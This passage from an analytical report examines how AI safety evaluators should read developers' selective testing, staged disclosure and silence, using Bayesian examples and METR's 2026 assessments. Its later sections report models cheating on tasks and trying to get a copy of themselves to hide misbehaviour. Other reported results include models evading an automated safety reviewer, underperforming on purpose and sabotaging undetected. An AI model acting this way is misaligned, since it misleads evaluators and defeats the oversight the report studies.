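| 2 | 36% | 54% |
| 3 | 49% | 47% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% |

An evaluator that requires 50% confidence should therefore reject a reported pass if the developer could have made three or more attempts. With ten attempts, a reported pass provides almost no information.

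Suspicion also harms honest developers. Suppose the evaluator can't tell whether a developer was prepared to run the test once or five times, and considers the two equally likely. It then estimates a 48% chance that a model with a reported pass is safe, and refuses approval. A developer that passed on its only run loses the approval it would have won if it could have proved there were no other runs.

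The full record would be far more informative than the pass alone. If the evaluator learned that the model had failed four times before passing, it would estimate about a 0.05% chance that the model is safe, because a safe model would hardly ever fail that often.

Real test runs are not fully independent. A model that fails a test tends to fail it again, so repeating the same test may help an unsafe model less than the table suggests. But a developer can also change the prompts, tools or grading between runs, which gives it more chances to find a version the model passes.

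Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender who can prove each result but can't prove that there are no others. Under a rule Lou calls "continuous disclosure", a sender who reveals a result must also reveal all the earlier ones. The developer in the example could not show the fifth run without the four failures. Lou proves that under this rule, running a series of private tests is equivalent to choosing a single test. The developer could still keep the entire series secret. The evaluator would also need to know when the series began, for example from an advance register of tests like those used for drug trials.

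### Private tests after a public one

Registering one test does not stop a developer from running others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) starts from this problem in medicine, where drug companies register some trials in advance but can run more after a drug is approved. A legal duty to report doesn't fully solve it. The paper cites a study of 4,209 trials that were required to report results in 2018 and 2019, of which only 40.9% met the one-year deadline.

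In their model, the sender first commits to a public test, and both sides see the result. The sender then learns how many additional tests it can run, a number the receiver doesn't know. It runs as many of these as it likes in private and chooses which results to reveal.

This limited commitment matters only if the evaluator is unsure how many extra tests the developer can run. Suppose the evaluator knows that the developer can run exactly three more. The developer can then run three uninformative tests and publish all the results, which proves that it isn't hiding any others.

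Even then, doubt matters only if the developer could gain from more selective disclosure after its best public test. Suppose an evaluator can refuse a model, recommend a limited release or recommend a full release, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the developer. The evaluator recommends a limited release if the chance that the model is safe is at least 1/3, and a full release if it is at least 2/3. After a public test, the evaluator puts that chance at exactly 1/3.

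If the developer can run one more test, it should choose one that shows conclusively whether the model is safe, and publish the result only if it is. Publishing a safe result would turn a limited release into a full one. If the model is unsafe, the developer stays silent and hopes to keep its limited release. But the evaluator can anticipate this. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer was able to run the extra test, silence lowers its belief that the model is safe from 33% to 20%, and it refuses even a limited release. It also refuses a developer that could not run the extra test.

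The developer can protect itself with a more revealing public test, but it then loses some of the benefit of choosing the test. Dai and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable for some beliefs that spread the receiver's doubt over many possible numbers of extra tests. If the receiver is nearly certain of the number, the sender can still do almost as well as with full commitment. This isn't guaranteed, because when the receiver can't rule out any number of extra tests, there is also an outcome in which it is so suspicious that the sender reveals everything in the public test.

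The simple approval example is an exception. After a public pass, the evaluator approves, so the developer gains nothing from another test. After a public failure, no further test can help, because the failure proves that the model is unsafe. The developer can therefore still win approval 60% of the time, however many private tests it could run. This reasoning does not apply to the developer that secretly ran a test five times, because it had not publicly committed to a first test and a single failure did not prove that its model was unsafe.

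An AI evaluator could apply this by asking how much testing a developer was able to do, as well as which tests it ran. This is probably easier to establish for studies that need scarce human experts than for automated tests, which a developer can easily repeat many times.

### Choosing not to test

A developer can also avoid bad results by not running tests that might produce them, and a duty to disclose can make skipping tests more attractive. Suppose again that a model's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the evaluator's estimate without a test is 0.5.

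If the developer may keep its results private, it can test the model, disclose the score if it is above 0.5, and otherwise say nothing. As long as the evaluator still takes silence to mean 0.5, this raises the expected estimate to 0.625. The evaluator will eventually distrust silence, and unravelling then leads developers to disclose lower scores too. If the developer must publish whatever it finds, a test is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it, and the expected estimate stays at 0.5. The developer will then skip the test if testing has even a small cost.

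In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that sellers in general will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary but, paradoxically, may not if it is mandatory. A well-enforced duty to disclose also makes it more believable that a developer with no results to report hasn't tested its model, so the evaluator has more reason to treat an untested model as average.

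Economists disagree about whether mandatory disclosure is worth the testing it discourages. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, because they waste effort learning some things that everyone would have found out later anyway. He concluded that sellers should have to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that mandatory disclosure is clearly better for consumers if firms' knowledge is fixed. But firms learn more about their products' risks when they are allowed to keep bad news to themselves, and that extra knowledge could make voluntary disclosure better for society overall.

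The second paper fits AI better because developers can act on what safety tests predict, for example by adding safeguards or delaying the release if they find a dangerous ability. Shavell's earlier conclusion is also less secure when the seller starts with more information than the buyer, as AI developers usually do compared with evaluators. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome in that case, and that voluntary disclosure can do better under certain conditions.

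Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information. In the example, secret testing raises the expected estimate by 0.125 as long as the evaluator still takes silence to mean 0.5. If hiding a result carried an expected fine worth 0.25, the developer would hide only scores below 0.25, and its gain from testing would fall to about 0.03. If the test costs 0.05, the developer would run it without the fine but not with it.

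This matters for proposals to make AI developers share more. *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) describes what METR thinks outsiders need to know. A duty to share information about risks would work best alongside a duty to run certain tests, because otherwise a developer could run fewer tests, have less to share, and still comply.

An evaluator could try to fill that gap by treating a missing test as a failure. But if it knows the developer did not run the test, its actual estimate is still 0.5, so the developer may expect it to relent. A law or published standard that bars approval without the test would be more credible because the evaluator could not waive it.

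Another option is for the evaluator to run the tests. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The companies could have refused the tests, but once they agreed, they could not keep METR from learning of a weakness just by not looking for it themselves.

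## Revealing evidence in stages

A developer that shows an evaluator all its evidence at once has little left to trade. The evaluator may have promised to advise on safeguards, hear the developer's objections before publishing, or tell the public that the developer cooperated. Once the evaluator has the evidence, it needs the developer less and has less reason to keep those promises.

The developer can't take the evidence back either. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew partly on non-public information that Anthropic had given METR for an earlier review. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. A developer worried about such a verdict may prefer to release its evidence a piece at a time and see how the evaluator uses each piece.

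Either side can stop after any stage, so whether they reach the last one depends on what each expects from the next stage.

### Selling information in pieces

The developer faces what economists call a hold-up problem, in which one side has to deliver first and the other can then refuse to pay. The problem is especially hard to avoid with information, because a buyer can't judge its value without seeing it and no longer needs to buy it afterward. *Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018) traces the problem to Kenneth Arrow's work in 1962 and cites gradual disclosure as one solution.

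That solution comes from *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016). In the paper's model, a firm is considering hiring an agent who may or may not be competent. The agent can prove her competence, but once the firm has seen the proof, it doesn't have to pay her for it. The paper shows when she should give part of the proof away and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs".

A simplified example shows why this works. The firm gains 1 from hiring a competent agent and loses 1 from hiring an incompetent one, so it hires only if it thinks she is at least 50% likely to be competent. Its initial estimate is exactly 50%. A competent agent passes every test. Before each test, the firm pays what the test is worth to it.

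If the agent sells one conclusive test, the firm has a 50% chance of gaining 1, so it pays 0.5. She could instead sell two tests:

- A third of incompetent agents pass the first test, so a pass raises the firm's belief to 75%. Hiring is then worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A pass happens two thirds of the time, so the firm pays 0.33.
- The second test is conclusive. It raises the value of the firm's decision from 0.5 to 0.75, so the firm pays another 0.25.

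A competent agent now collects 0.58 instead of 0.5. An incompetent one usually fails the first test and misses the second payment, so she collects only 0.42 on average. If the agent splits the proof into ever smaller pieces, a competent agent's total approaches 0.69. She is worth 1 to the firm, so she still captures only part of the value, as Hörner and Skrzypacz found. An earlier draft of their paper shows that she can capture all of it with a mediator's help.

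The agent gives some proof away when the firm starts out doubtful. If the firm's belief is 20%, evidence that raises it to 50% is worth nothing on its own, because the firm still gains nothing by hiring. But once the belief reaches 50%, the agent can sell the rest of the proof for at least 0.5, whereas a single conclusive test sold at the start would have brought in 0.2.

The two sides don't need to trust each other until the last piece. Before then, the agent delivers each piece to get the next payment, and the firm pays to see the next piece. After the last payment the agent has nothing more to earn, and the bargain holds only because she loses nothing by revealing the last piece. If she did lose something, she would withhold the piece, so the firm would not pay for it. The piece before it would then become the last one, and the same reasoning would apply. This seriously limits the method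 for AI developers, whose evidence often contains trade secrets.

AI evaluators also don't usually pay developers for evidence. They can offer feedback, credit for cooperating or a chance to correct errors, but these are harder than money to divide into small amounts that match each piece of evidence.

Staged selling helps most when the seller already knows that the evidence is good. In the example, competent and incompetent agents together collect an average of 0.5 whether there is one test or two. *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, 2025) points out that a seller in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model who did not yet know whether she was competent would be indifferent between selling the evidence all at once and selling it in stages.

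Rivera Mora and Rodriguez give another reason for stages, which is that the two sides may disagree. In their example, a manager thinks there is a 90% chance that a company's data is safe, while the seller of a security test thinks the chance is 50%. The manager would pay only 0.1 for a conclusive test. The seller first offers a free test that will either settle the question or leave the manager at 50%, in which case the manager will pay 0.5 for the full answer. The seller thinks there is a 5/9 chance that the manager will end up at 50%, so it expects to earn 0.28. Giving away the first disclosure can therefore raise the price of the second. They find that a regulator trying to protect buyers might even ban free samples.

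The developer can also be the buyer, if it pays a testing company for evidence to show to others. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) covers this case. There, the seller sets its fees so that one more piece of evidence always looks worth buying, given what the market already believes. The buyer then can't credibly refuse to continue.

### When the evaluator expects too little

An evaluator spends staff time on every stage, so it may give up if it doubts the next one will be useful. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) studies this problem in a theoretical model where neither side can commit to continue. In an AI version, the developer runs a stream of small tests, and both sides see every result. Testing uses resources on both sides. At any moment, the evaluator can approve the AI model, reject it or wait for more evidence, and the developer can pause testing.

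In the earlier example, the evaluator thinks a model is 30% likely to be safe and approves it if that probability reaches 50%. Passing the developer's best single test raised the probability to exactly 50%, and the test gave the evaluator no benefit. If reviewing the test takes any time or resources, the evaluator is better off refusing approval immediately.

Persuasion can then collapse. A developer that expects the evaluator to walk away in a moment tries for a quick breakthrough that would only just reach 50%. Such evidence isn't worth waiting for, so the evaluator is right to leave. Che and colleagues prove that this can happen however low the cost of testing is.

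But a better outcome can also sustain itself. Suppose the evaluator expects the tests to continue until it is 75% sure. If the developer pauses at 50%, the evaluator won't approve, because it expects the tests to resume shortly. The developer gains nothing from pausing, so it continues. Che and colleagues call this a "virtuous cycle" of beliefs, because the evaluator's expectation that testing will continue gives the developer a reason to continue it.

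The approval rate depends on how sure the evaluator expects to become. Bayes' rule gives the figures for a starting belief of 30%.

| Belief at which testing ends in approval | Approval rate | Evaluator's decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 40% | 90% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% |

The evaluator compares the gain in correct decisions with the cost of listening. Let the developer look only for conclusive proof of danger, so that the evaluator's belief creeps upward for as long as none appears. Measure time in units of the average wait for that proof when the model is unsafe, and let c be the cost of one unit. The paper's formula for the expected cost of moving from belief p to target p* is:

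cost = [p × ln( (p*/(1 − p*)) × ((1 − p)/p) ) + 1 − p/p*] × c

Starting from 30%, a target of 60% costs 0.88c and a target of 75% costs 1.18c. If a correct decision is worth 1, the gains are 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, so the evaluator will wait for 60% only if c is below about 0.11, but will wait for 75% if c is below about 0.17. When evaluation is expensive, a developer therefore has to offer more evidence for the evaluator to wait at all.

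As the cost falls towards zero, any approval rate between 30% and 60% becomes possible. Rates between zero and 30% do not, because a developer with a patient evaluator could always run fully revealing tests and win approval for every safe model. A rate of zero remains possible whatever the cost, since the evaluator may still expect nothing useful, so making evaluations cheaper is not enough to rule it out. A published test plan might help even if it isn't binding, because it gives the evaluator a reason to expect more.

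The developer's right to pause also matters. In Henry and Ottaviani's earlier model of regulatory approval, an applicant that stops testing has to abandon its application. Che and colleagues explain that the regulator can then force the applicant to keep testing, and the only outcome is the one best for the regulator.

The model also predicts which tests the developer will choose. When the evaluator is nearly convinced, the developer usually looks for disqualifying evidence, and the evaluator grows more confident the longer testing finds none. When the evaluator is about to give up, the developer tries a test that rarely succeeds but would be persuasive if it did. Each failure makes the evaluator more doubtful. A sudden switch from thorough testing to impressive demonstrations may therefore mean that the developer expects the evaluation to end soon.

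### A three-stage example

An example with three tests shows how each side decides when to stop. The evaluator initially believes there is a 50% chance that the AI model is safe. As in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, a safe model passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 50% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so this probability rises to 64%, then 76%, then 85%.

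The evaluator gains 100 from approving a safe model, loses 300 from approving an unsafe one and gets nothing from refusing, so it approves if it is at least 75% sure the model is safe. The developer gains 100 from approval and loses 1 for each test. Both sides see every result, and a decision to stop is final. A single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.2, and the remaining tests can't raise the evaluator's belief above 39%, so any failure ends in refusal.

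The way to solve the game is to start from the end.

After two passes, the evaluator is 76% sure and will approve if testing stops. A third test would cut the developer's chance of approval from 100% to 81%, so the developer stops. The evaluator would have preferred a third test, because approving now is worth 5.7 to it on average, while deciding after another test would be worth 33.4 before costs. It still approves, because refusing is worth nothing.

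After one pass, the evaluator knows it will see at most one more test. It has a 75.7% chance of reaching an approval worth 5.7, so continuing is worth 4.3. If a test costs it more than that, it stops and refuses.

At the start, the model has a 70% chance of passing the first test, so the whole evaluation is worth 3.0. The evaluator expects to run 1.7 tests, because it needs the second only if the model passes the first. The evaluator begins only if each test costs it less than about 1.8.

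If the developer were bound to run the third test after two passes, the evaluation would be worth 17.7 to the evaluator and involve 2.23 tests on average. The evaluator would then begin if each test cost no more than about 7.9.

| Evaluator's cost per test | Developer free to stop | Developer bound to continue after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | Up to two tests, 53% approval | Up to three tests, 43% approval |
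| 1.8 to 7.9 | No evaluation, no approval | Up to three tests, 43% approval |
| Above 7.9 | No evaluation, no approval | No evaluation, no approval |

When the evaluation cost is 5, the developer's freedom to stop hurts both sides. The evaluator never starts because it foresees that the developer would benefit from stopping after two passes. When the cost is 1, the developer prefers to keep this freedom because it raises the chance of approval by ten percentage points. A lower evaluation cost can therefore make a developer less willing to commit.

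The evaluator could instead solve the problem by committing to a published standard. If the standard prevented it from approving any model below 80%, a developer with two passes would have to take the third test. Without such a standard, the developer can expect the evaluator to approve the model at 76%. The virtuous cycle in Che and colleagues' model doesn't solve the problem either, because the evaluator has no reason to wait for a developer that has stopped testing for good.

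Other research suggests that limited commitment can slow disclosure. *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems with Incentives* (2026) studies a relationship that has to remain worthwhile for the agent at every stage. Under certain conditions, limited commitment either delays disclosure or leaves its timing unchanged. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025) studies a sender who can commit to a disclosure policy, including when to stop. Under one such policy, the sender reveals all evidence as it arrives and then publicly announces that there will be no more, so the listener doesn't waste resources waiting for it.

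The three-stage example also assumes that the tests are independent of one another and that the developer runs no hidden tests, which Dai and colleagues showed can undermine a public test. If the developer could secretly repeat each failed test once, it would report a pass 99% of the time for a safe model and 75% of the time for an unsafe one. Three reported passes would then raise the evaluator's belief that the model is safe only to 70%, and the evaluator would never approve.

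### When to disclose

A developer that releases evidence in stages can also choose when to release each piece. Disclosure is irreversible, so waiting has value. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) explores this in a model where investors don't know whether a firm has any information and outside news arrives later.

In the earlier example, the developer has a test result with 75% probability, and the evaluator estimates a silent developer's score at 0.33. Suppose outside news, perhaps about a similar model, is due next month. It is equally likely to be good, which would raise that estimate to 0.46, or bad, which would lower it to 0.20. The developer has a score of 0.35 and cares equally about the evaluator's estimate this month and next.

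If the developer discloses now, its estimate is 0.35 in both months, for a total of 0.70. If it waits, its estimate is 0.33 this month. Next month it can stay silent after good news and get 0.46, or disclose after bad news and get 0.35. Waiting gives an average total of 0.735, so the developer waits. If no news were due, it would disclose now.

In this example, a developer does better by waiting if its score is below about 0.37. When bad news arrives, all the developers withholding scores between 0.20 and 0.37 disclose together, whereas none of them does after good news. Acharya describes a similar asymmetry among real companies, whose earnings warnings cluster within an industry and come faster in poor market conditions.

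The theory can also predict an "information blackout", in which firms disclose nothing voluntarily until the public news is out. An evaluator should therefore be a little less suspicious of silence just before expected news, since some silent developers have middling results and are only waiting for the news. It should also be careful about praising a developer for candour after another company's accident, because the developer may have had the result for months. According to Acharya and colleagues, bad news prompts disclosure in this way only when firms had the chance to disclose beforehand.

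The model in *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) suggests that evaluators shouldn't reward early disclosure, even though a developer that speaks up quickly can seem less likely to be hiding something. In the model, a manager may learn two separate facts over two periods, and investors don't know when the manager learned either one. If the manager ends up disclosing only one, investors value the firm at least as highly when that disclosure came in the second period as when it came in the first.

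The reason lies in what investors infer about the undisclosed fact. Suppose a developer shows the result of test A but never that of test B. The evaluator considers three explanations:

- The developer has no result for test B. This has a 60% probability, and the expected score is 0.5.
- It is hiding a score of 0.3, with a 20% probability.
- It is hiding a score of 0.1, also with a 20% probability.

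The average is 0.38. This is the right estimate if the developer disclosed A in the first period.

Now suppose the developer disclosed nothing in the first period and A in the second. It might have had B's result from the start. But if it had only B's result in the first period, and that result was 0.3, it would have disclosed it then, because complete silence looked even worse. If that rules out half of the cases in which it is hiding a 0.3, the average of the remaining cases rises to 0.39, because the excluded scores were below the average, though not the worst.

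The effect is small in this example, and Guttman and colleagues prove it only for outcomes in which a higher disclosed score always earns a higher valuation and investors treat the two facts alike. When the manager learns something must also be unrelated to whether it is good news. That may not hold for AI developers, who can hurry a test they expect to pass. So the finding shows that early disclosure is weaker evidence of openness than it looks, but not that late disclosure deserves a reward.

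Managers in the model disclose more in the first period when they care more about the short-term share price, for example before issuing new shares. A developer about to launch an AI model or raise money may likewise disclose early because it needs a good opinion soon.

Evaluators can reduce these problems by asking when each result became available. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) finds that without such dates, senders sometimes withhold even good evidence that would have immediately improved the receiver's opinion. The computer logs that could confirm a list of tests could also supply these dates.

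### Four companies in one staged assessment

METR ran a process with several stages in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It was a pilot, and METR described how it worked:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was progressing.
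2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. Until it approved some, it could leave the pilot silently.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not as a request for approval. It made minor edits in response, either for accuracy or to add information.

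The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. It also said the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than previous outside evaluations had.

The hold-up problem in this pilot ran in the opposite direction from the one in Hörner and Skrzypacz, where the agent fears that the firm will take her evidence and not pay. METR delivered its private reports before the companies had approved anything for publication, so a company could have used METR's analysis to fix its own weaknesses and then left. By delivering first, METR gave up much of its bargaining power and had to rely on the companies wanting public credit or a continued relationship.

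The right to leave silently makes companies more willing to join. Suppose a company thinks it has a 70% chance of a good assessment. It would gain 10 if a good assessment were published and lose 40 if a bad one were. If it can't leave, joining is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so it declines. If it can leave silently after a bad private report, it avoids the loss and joining is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it accepts. Without this right, the process might have fewer participants, or none.

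The right to leave silently also makes participation less informative. Without an exit, a company in this example would join only if it were more than 80% confident of a good assessment, so joining would be evidence of confidence. If it can leave silently, it gains from joining even with a 10% chance of a good assessment. When a company stays, readers learn only that it preferred the version of the report it had approved to leaving unnoticed. Readers also can't tell from a report on four companies whether four joined or six joined and two left. METR's offer of an exit does not mean that any company used it, but a company whose assessment went badly enough could have left without readers knowing.

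Making departures public would be a compromise. If a company lost 20 by leaving publicly, joining would still be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and readers would know who had left. But the real losses could easily be large enough to deter companies, and METR had no established process to offer them as a guide.

METR said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted where they had done so only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, and that companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without any note in the report. METR said it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it had marked.

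METR also said that it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions partly because it needed good working relationships with companies. For the same reason, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stood by its claims and conclusions.

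These choices matter most to readers who want to know about a particular company. METR's overall conclusions deserve considerable weight, because METR saw the redacted material and said whether it mattered. But if the report doesn't criticise a company, that is only weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticise, and the report is a poor guide to which of the four companies is safest.

The pilot gave companies less scope to wait for outside news or a better result, because METR assessed all four over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than with each model release. Companies could still choose what to share during that period. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and called for future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies should disclose, both to the assessor and to the public.

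## How evaluators interpret silence, gaps and bad news

An evaluator has to interpret what a developer leaves out as well as what it shows. Dai and colleagues point out that people falsify data less often than they hide or delay it, and that falsification typically carries harsher penalties. Evaluators therefore probably have more to fear from gaps in the evidence than from forged results.

Bayes' rule applies to a missing result, a refusal, a delay or a volunteered admission just as it does to a test result. The inference from each depends on what the evaluator thinks the developer knows and wants.

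### Missing results, refusals, delays and admissions

A result may be missing because the developer is hiding it, never ran the test or failed to notice a problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found its own incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. Its earlier silence reflected weak detection, not concealment. METR (2026) also noted minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

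Even when an evaluator is sure that a developer is hiding a result, it shouldn't always assume the worst possible result. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, more detailed evidence costs more, and silence implies the lowest result that the sender's chosen test could have produced. For example, a cheap test might only sort models into two groups, with average scores of 0.4 and 0.8. If the evaluator can work out that the developer would have chosen this test, it should take silence to mean 0.4 rather than the worst possible score of 0.

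Refusals are hard to interpret when developers have legitimate reasons to refuse. Suppose good and bad results are equally likely. Developers with bad results refuse a request for access 80% of the time, and those with good results refuse 40% of the time to protect trade secrets. A refusal then raises the probability of a bad result from 50% to 67%. Now suppose the evaluator offers to inspect the evidence on the developer's own premises. If developers with good results then refuse only 10% of the time, while those with bad results still refuse 80% of the time, a refusal raises the probability to 89%. An evaluator can therefore learn more from a refusal by first addressing the legitimate reasons for it. The public learns nothing from the refusal if the developer can withdraw without public disclosure.

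A delay becomes more suspicious over time, and how quickly depends on how long honest checking takes. Suppose 20% of developers will never publish a result, the rest are honest, and each week half of the honest developers still checking finish and publish. A developer that hasn't published after one week has a 33% chance of never publishing. After four weeks, the chance is 80%. If only a quarter finished each week, the chance after four weeks would be 44%. An evaluator that doesn't know how long a test normally takes can easily mistake a thorough developer for one that is hiding a result.

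An admission can change the evaluator's opinion of the developer's honesty as well as of its safety. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed several lapses, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), said the report moderately improved his opinion of the company, assuming it had not silently left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all, so for a reader like him the admissions were stronger evidence of candour than of danger.

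### Whether people are sceptical enough

Unravelling works only if the audience is suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory. A sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, only senders with a 1 should stay silent, and receivers should respond to silence by guessing 1.

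In practice, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing. This suggests that senders were exploiting receivers' lack of scepticism, not just misunderstanding the game.

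Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied American salad dressings before and after a law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. When every dressing had to carry a label, the fattiest lost market share, which should not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings.

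AI evaluators consider developers' motives as part of their job, so they may interpret silence better than students or shoppers do. But they rarely get the feedback that helped receivers in laboratory experiments. An evaluator that wrongly gives a silent developer the benefit of the doubt may not find out until after an incident or a leak, if at all.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose AI systems when they don't know which ones are good. The researchers gave 330 participants 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could rely on their own judgement or pick one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

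Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, which was misleadingly high for a third of the lemons. Another group, which faced nine lemons, saw both the accuracy score and a data-quality rating that exposed all nine.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is good | Extra coins earned per task with accuracy scores (30 coins per correct answer) |
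|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36 |
| 6 | 67% | 24 |
| 9 | 25% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Participants who saw no information overestimated the number of low-quality AI systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly, even though they learned after every decision whether it had been correct. Feedback on outcomes may therefore not be enough to teach people how suspicious to be. Accuracy scores helped participants choose better systems but did not change how often they used AI.

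Participants with full information could always identify the good system, yet they used AI for only 57.7% of decisions, which shows that people can trust too little even when information is complete. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. The study also shows that people can trust too much when information is missing, but it doesn't test how they interpret deliberate silence, because the researchers decided what each group saw.

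### Admitted misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found bad news reassuring. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

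METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI had caught and reported these problems, because this suggested OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use extensively, sharing incidents with METR, and not training against the model's chain of thought, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

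A simplified example shows how bad news can reassure an evaluator and good news can worry it. Suppose a developer's monitoring is either strong or weak. If a model misbehaves, the developer reports incidents 90% of the time with strong monitoring and 20% of the time with weak monitoring. A safe model has no incidents. The evaluator initially thinks the monitoring is 60% likely to be strong. If the developer reports incidents:

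P(strong monitoring, given incidents) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 87%

The developer then releases a new model and reports no incidents. There are two explanations for this clean record: the model is safe, or it misbehaves without detection. Before seeing the record, the evaluator thought the model was 30% likely to be safe. If it still thinks the monitoring is 87% likely to be strong, a misbehaving model would have a clean record about 19% of the time, so:

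P(safe, given a clean record) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.19) ≈ 69%

But suppose the evaluator believes the new model is good at evading monitors, so the monitoring is only 30% likely to be strong against it. A misbehaving model would then have a clean record 59% of the time, and seeing a clean record would raise the chance that the model is safe to only 42%.

| | Old model, incidents reported | New model, clean record, same trust in monitoring | New model, clean record, suspected evasion |
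|---|---|---|---|
| Model is safe | 0% | 69% | 42% |
| Monitoring is strong | 87% | 74% | 16% |
| Model misbehaves and monitoring is weak | 13% | 17% | 55% |

In both cases, the clean record makes the evaluator more confident that the new model is safe but less confident in the monitoring. METR's concern corresponds to the last row, where the developer is unlikely to notice a serious problem in time.

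METR's reasoning is weakest where it moves from obvious misbehaviour to hidden misbehaviour. METR described Sol's problems as fairly overt, and a monitor that catches these may still miss cheating that is more carefully hidden. Readers also have to allow for what METR might have been unable to publish, since OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said, however, that OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions.

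### A cleaner record and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its visible misbehaviour was much rarer than Sol's. METR had anticipated that this might happen with later models. The table gives results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits target planted in a hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
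| Tried to get around an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused unintended outcomes in simulated office work, without a policy on when to ask for confirmation | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

However, Astra was also harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports these results alongside the improved behaviour. Had it left them out, evaluators would have had less reason to doubt the improvement.

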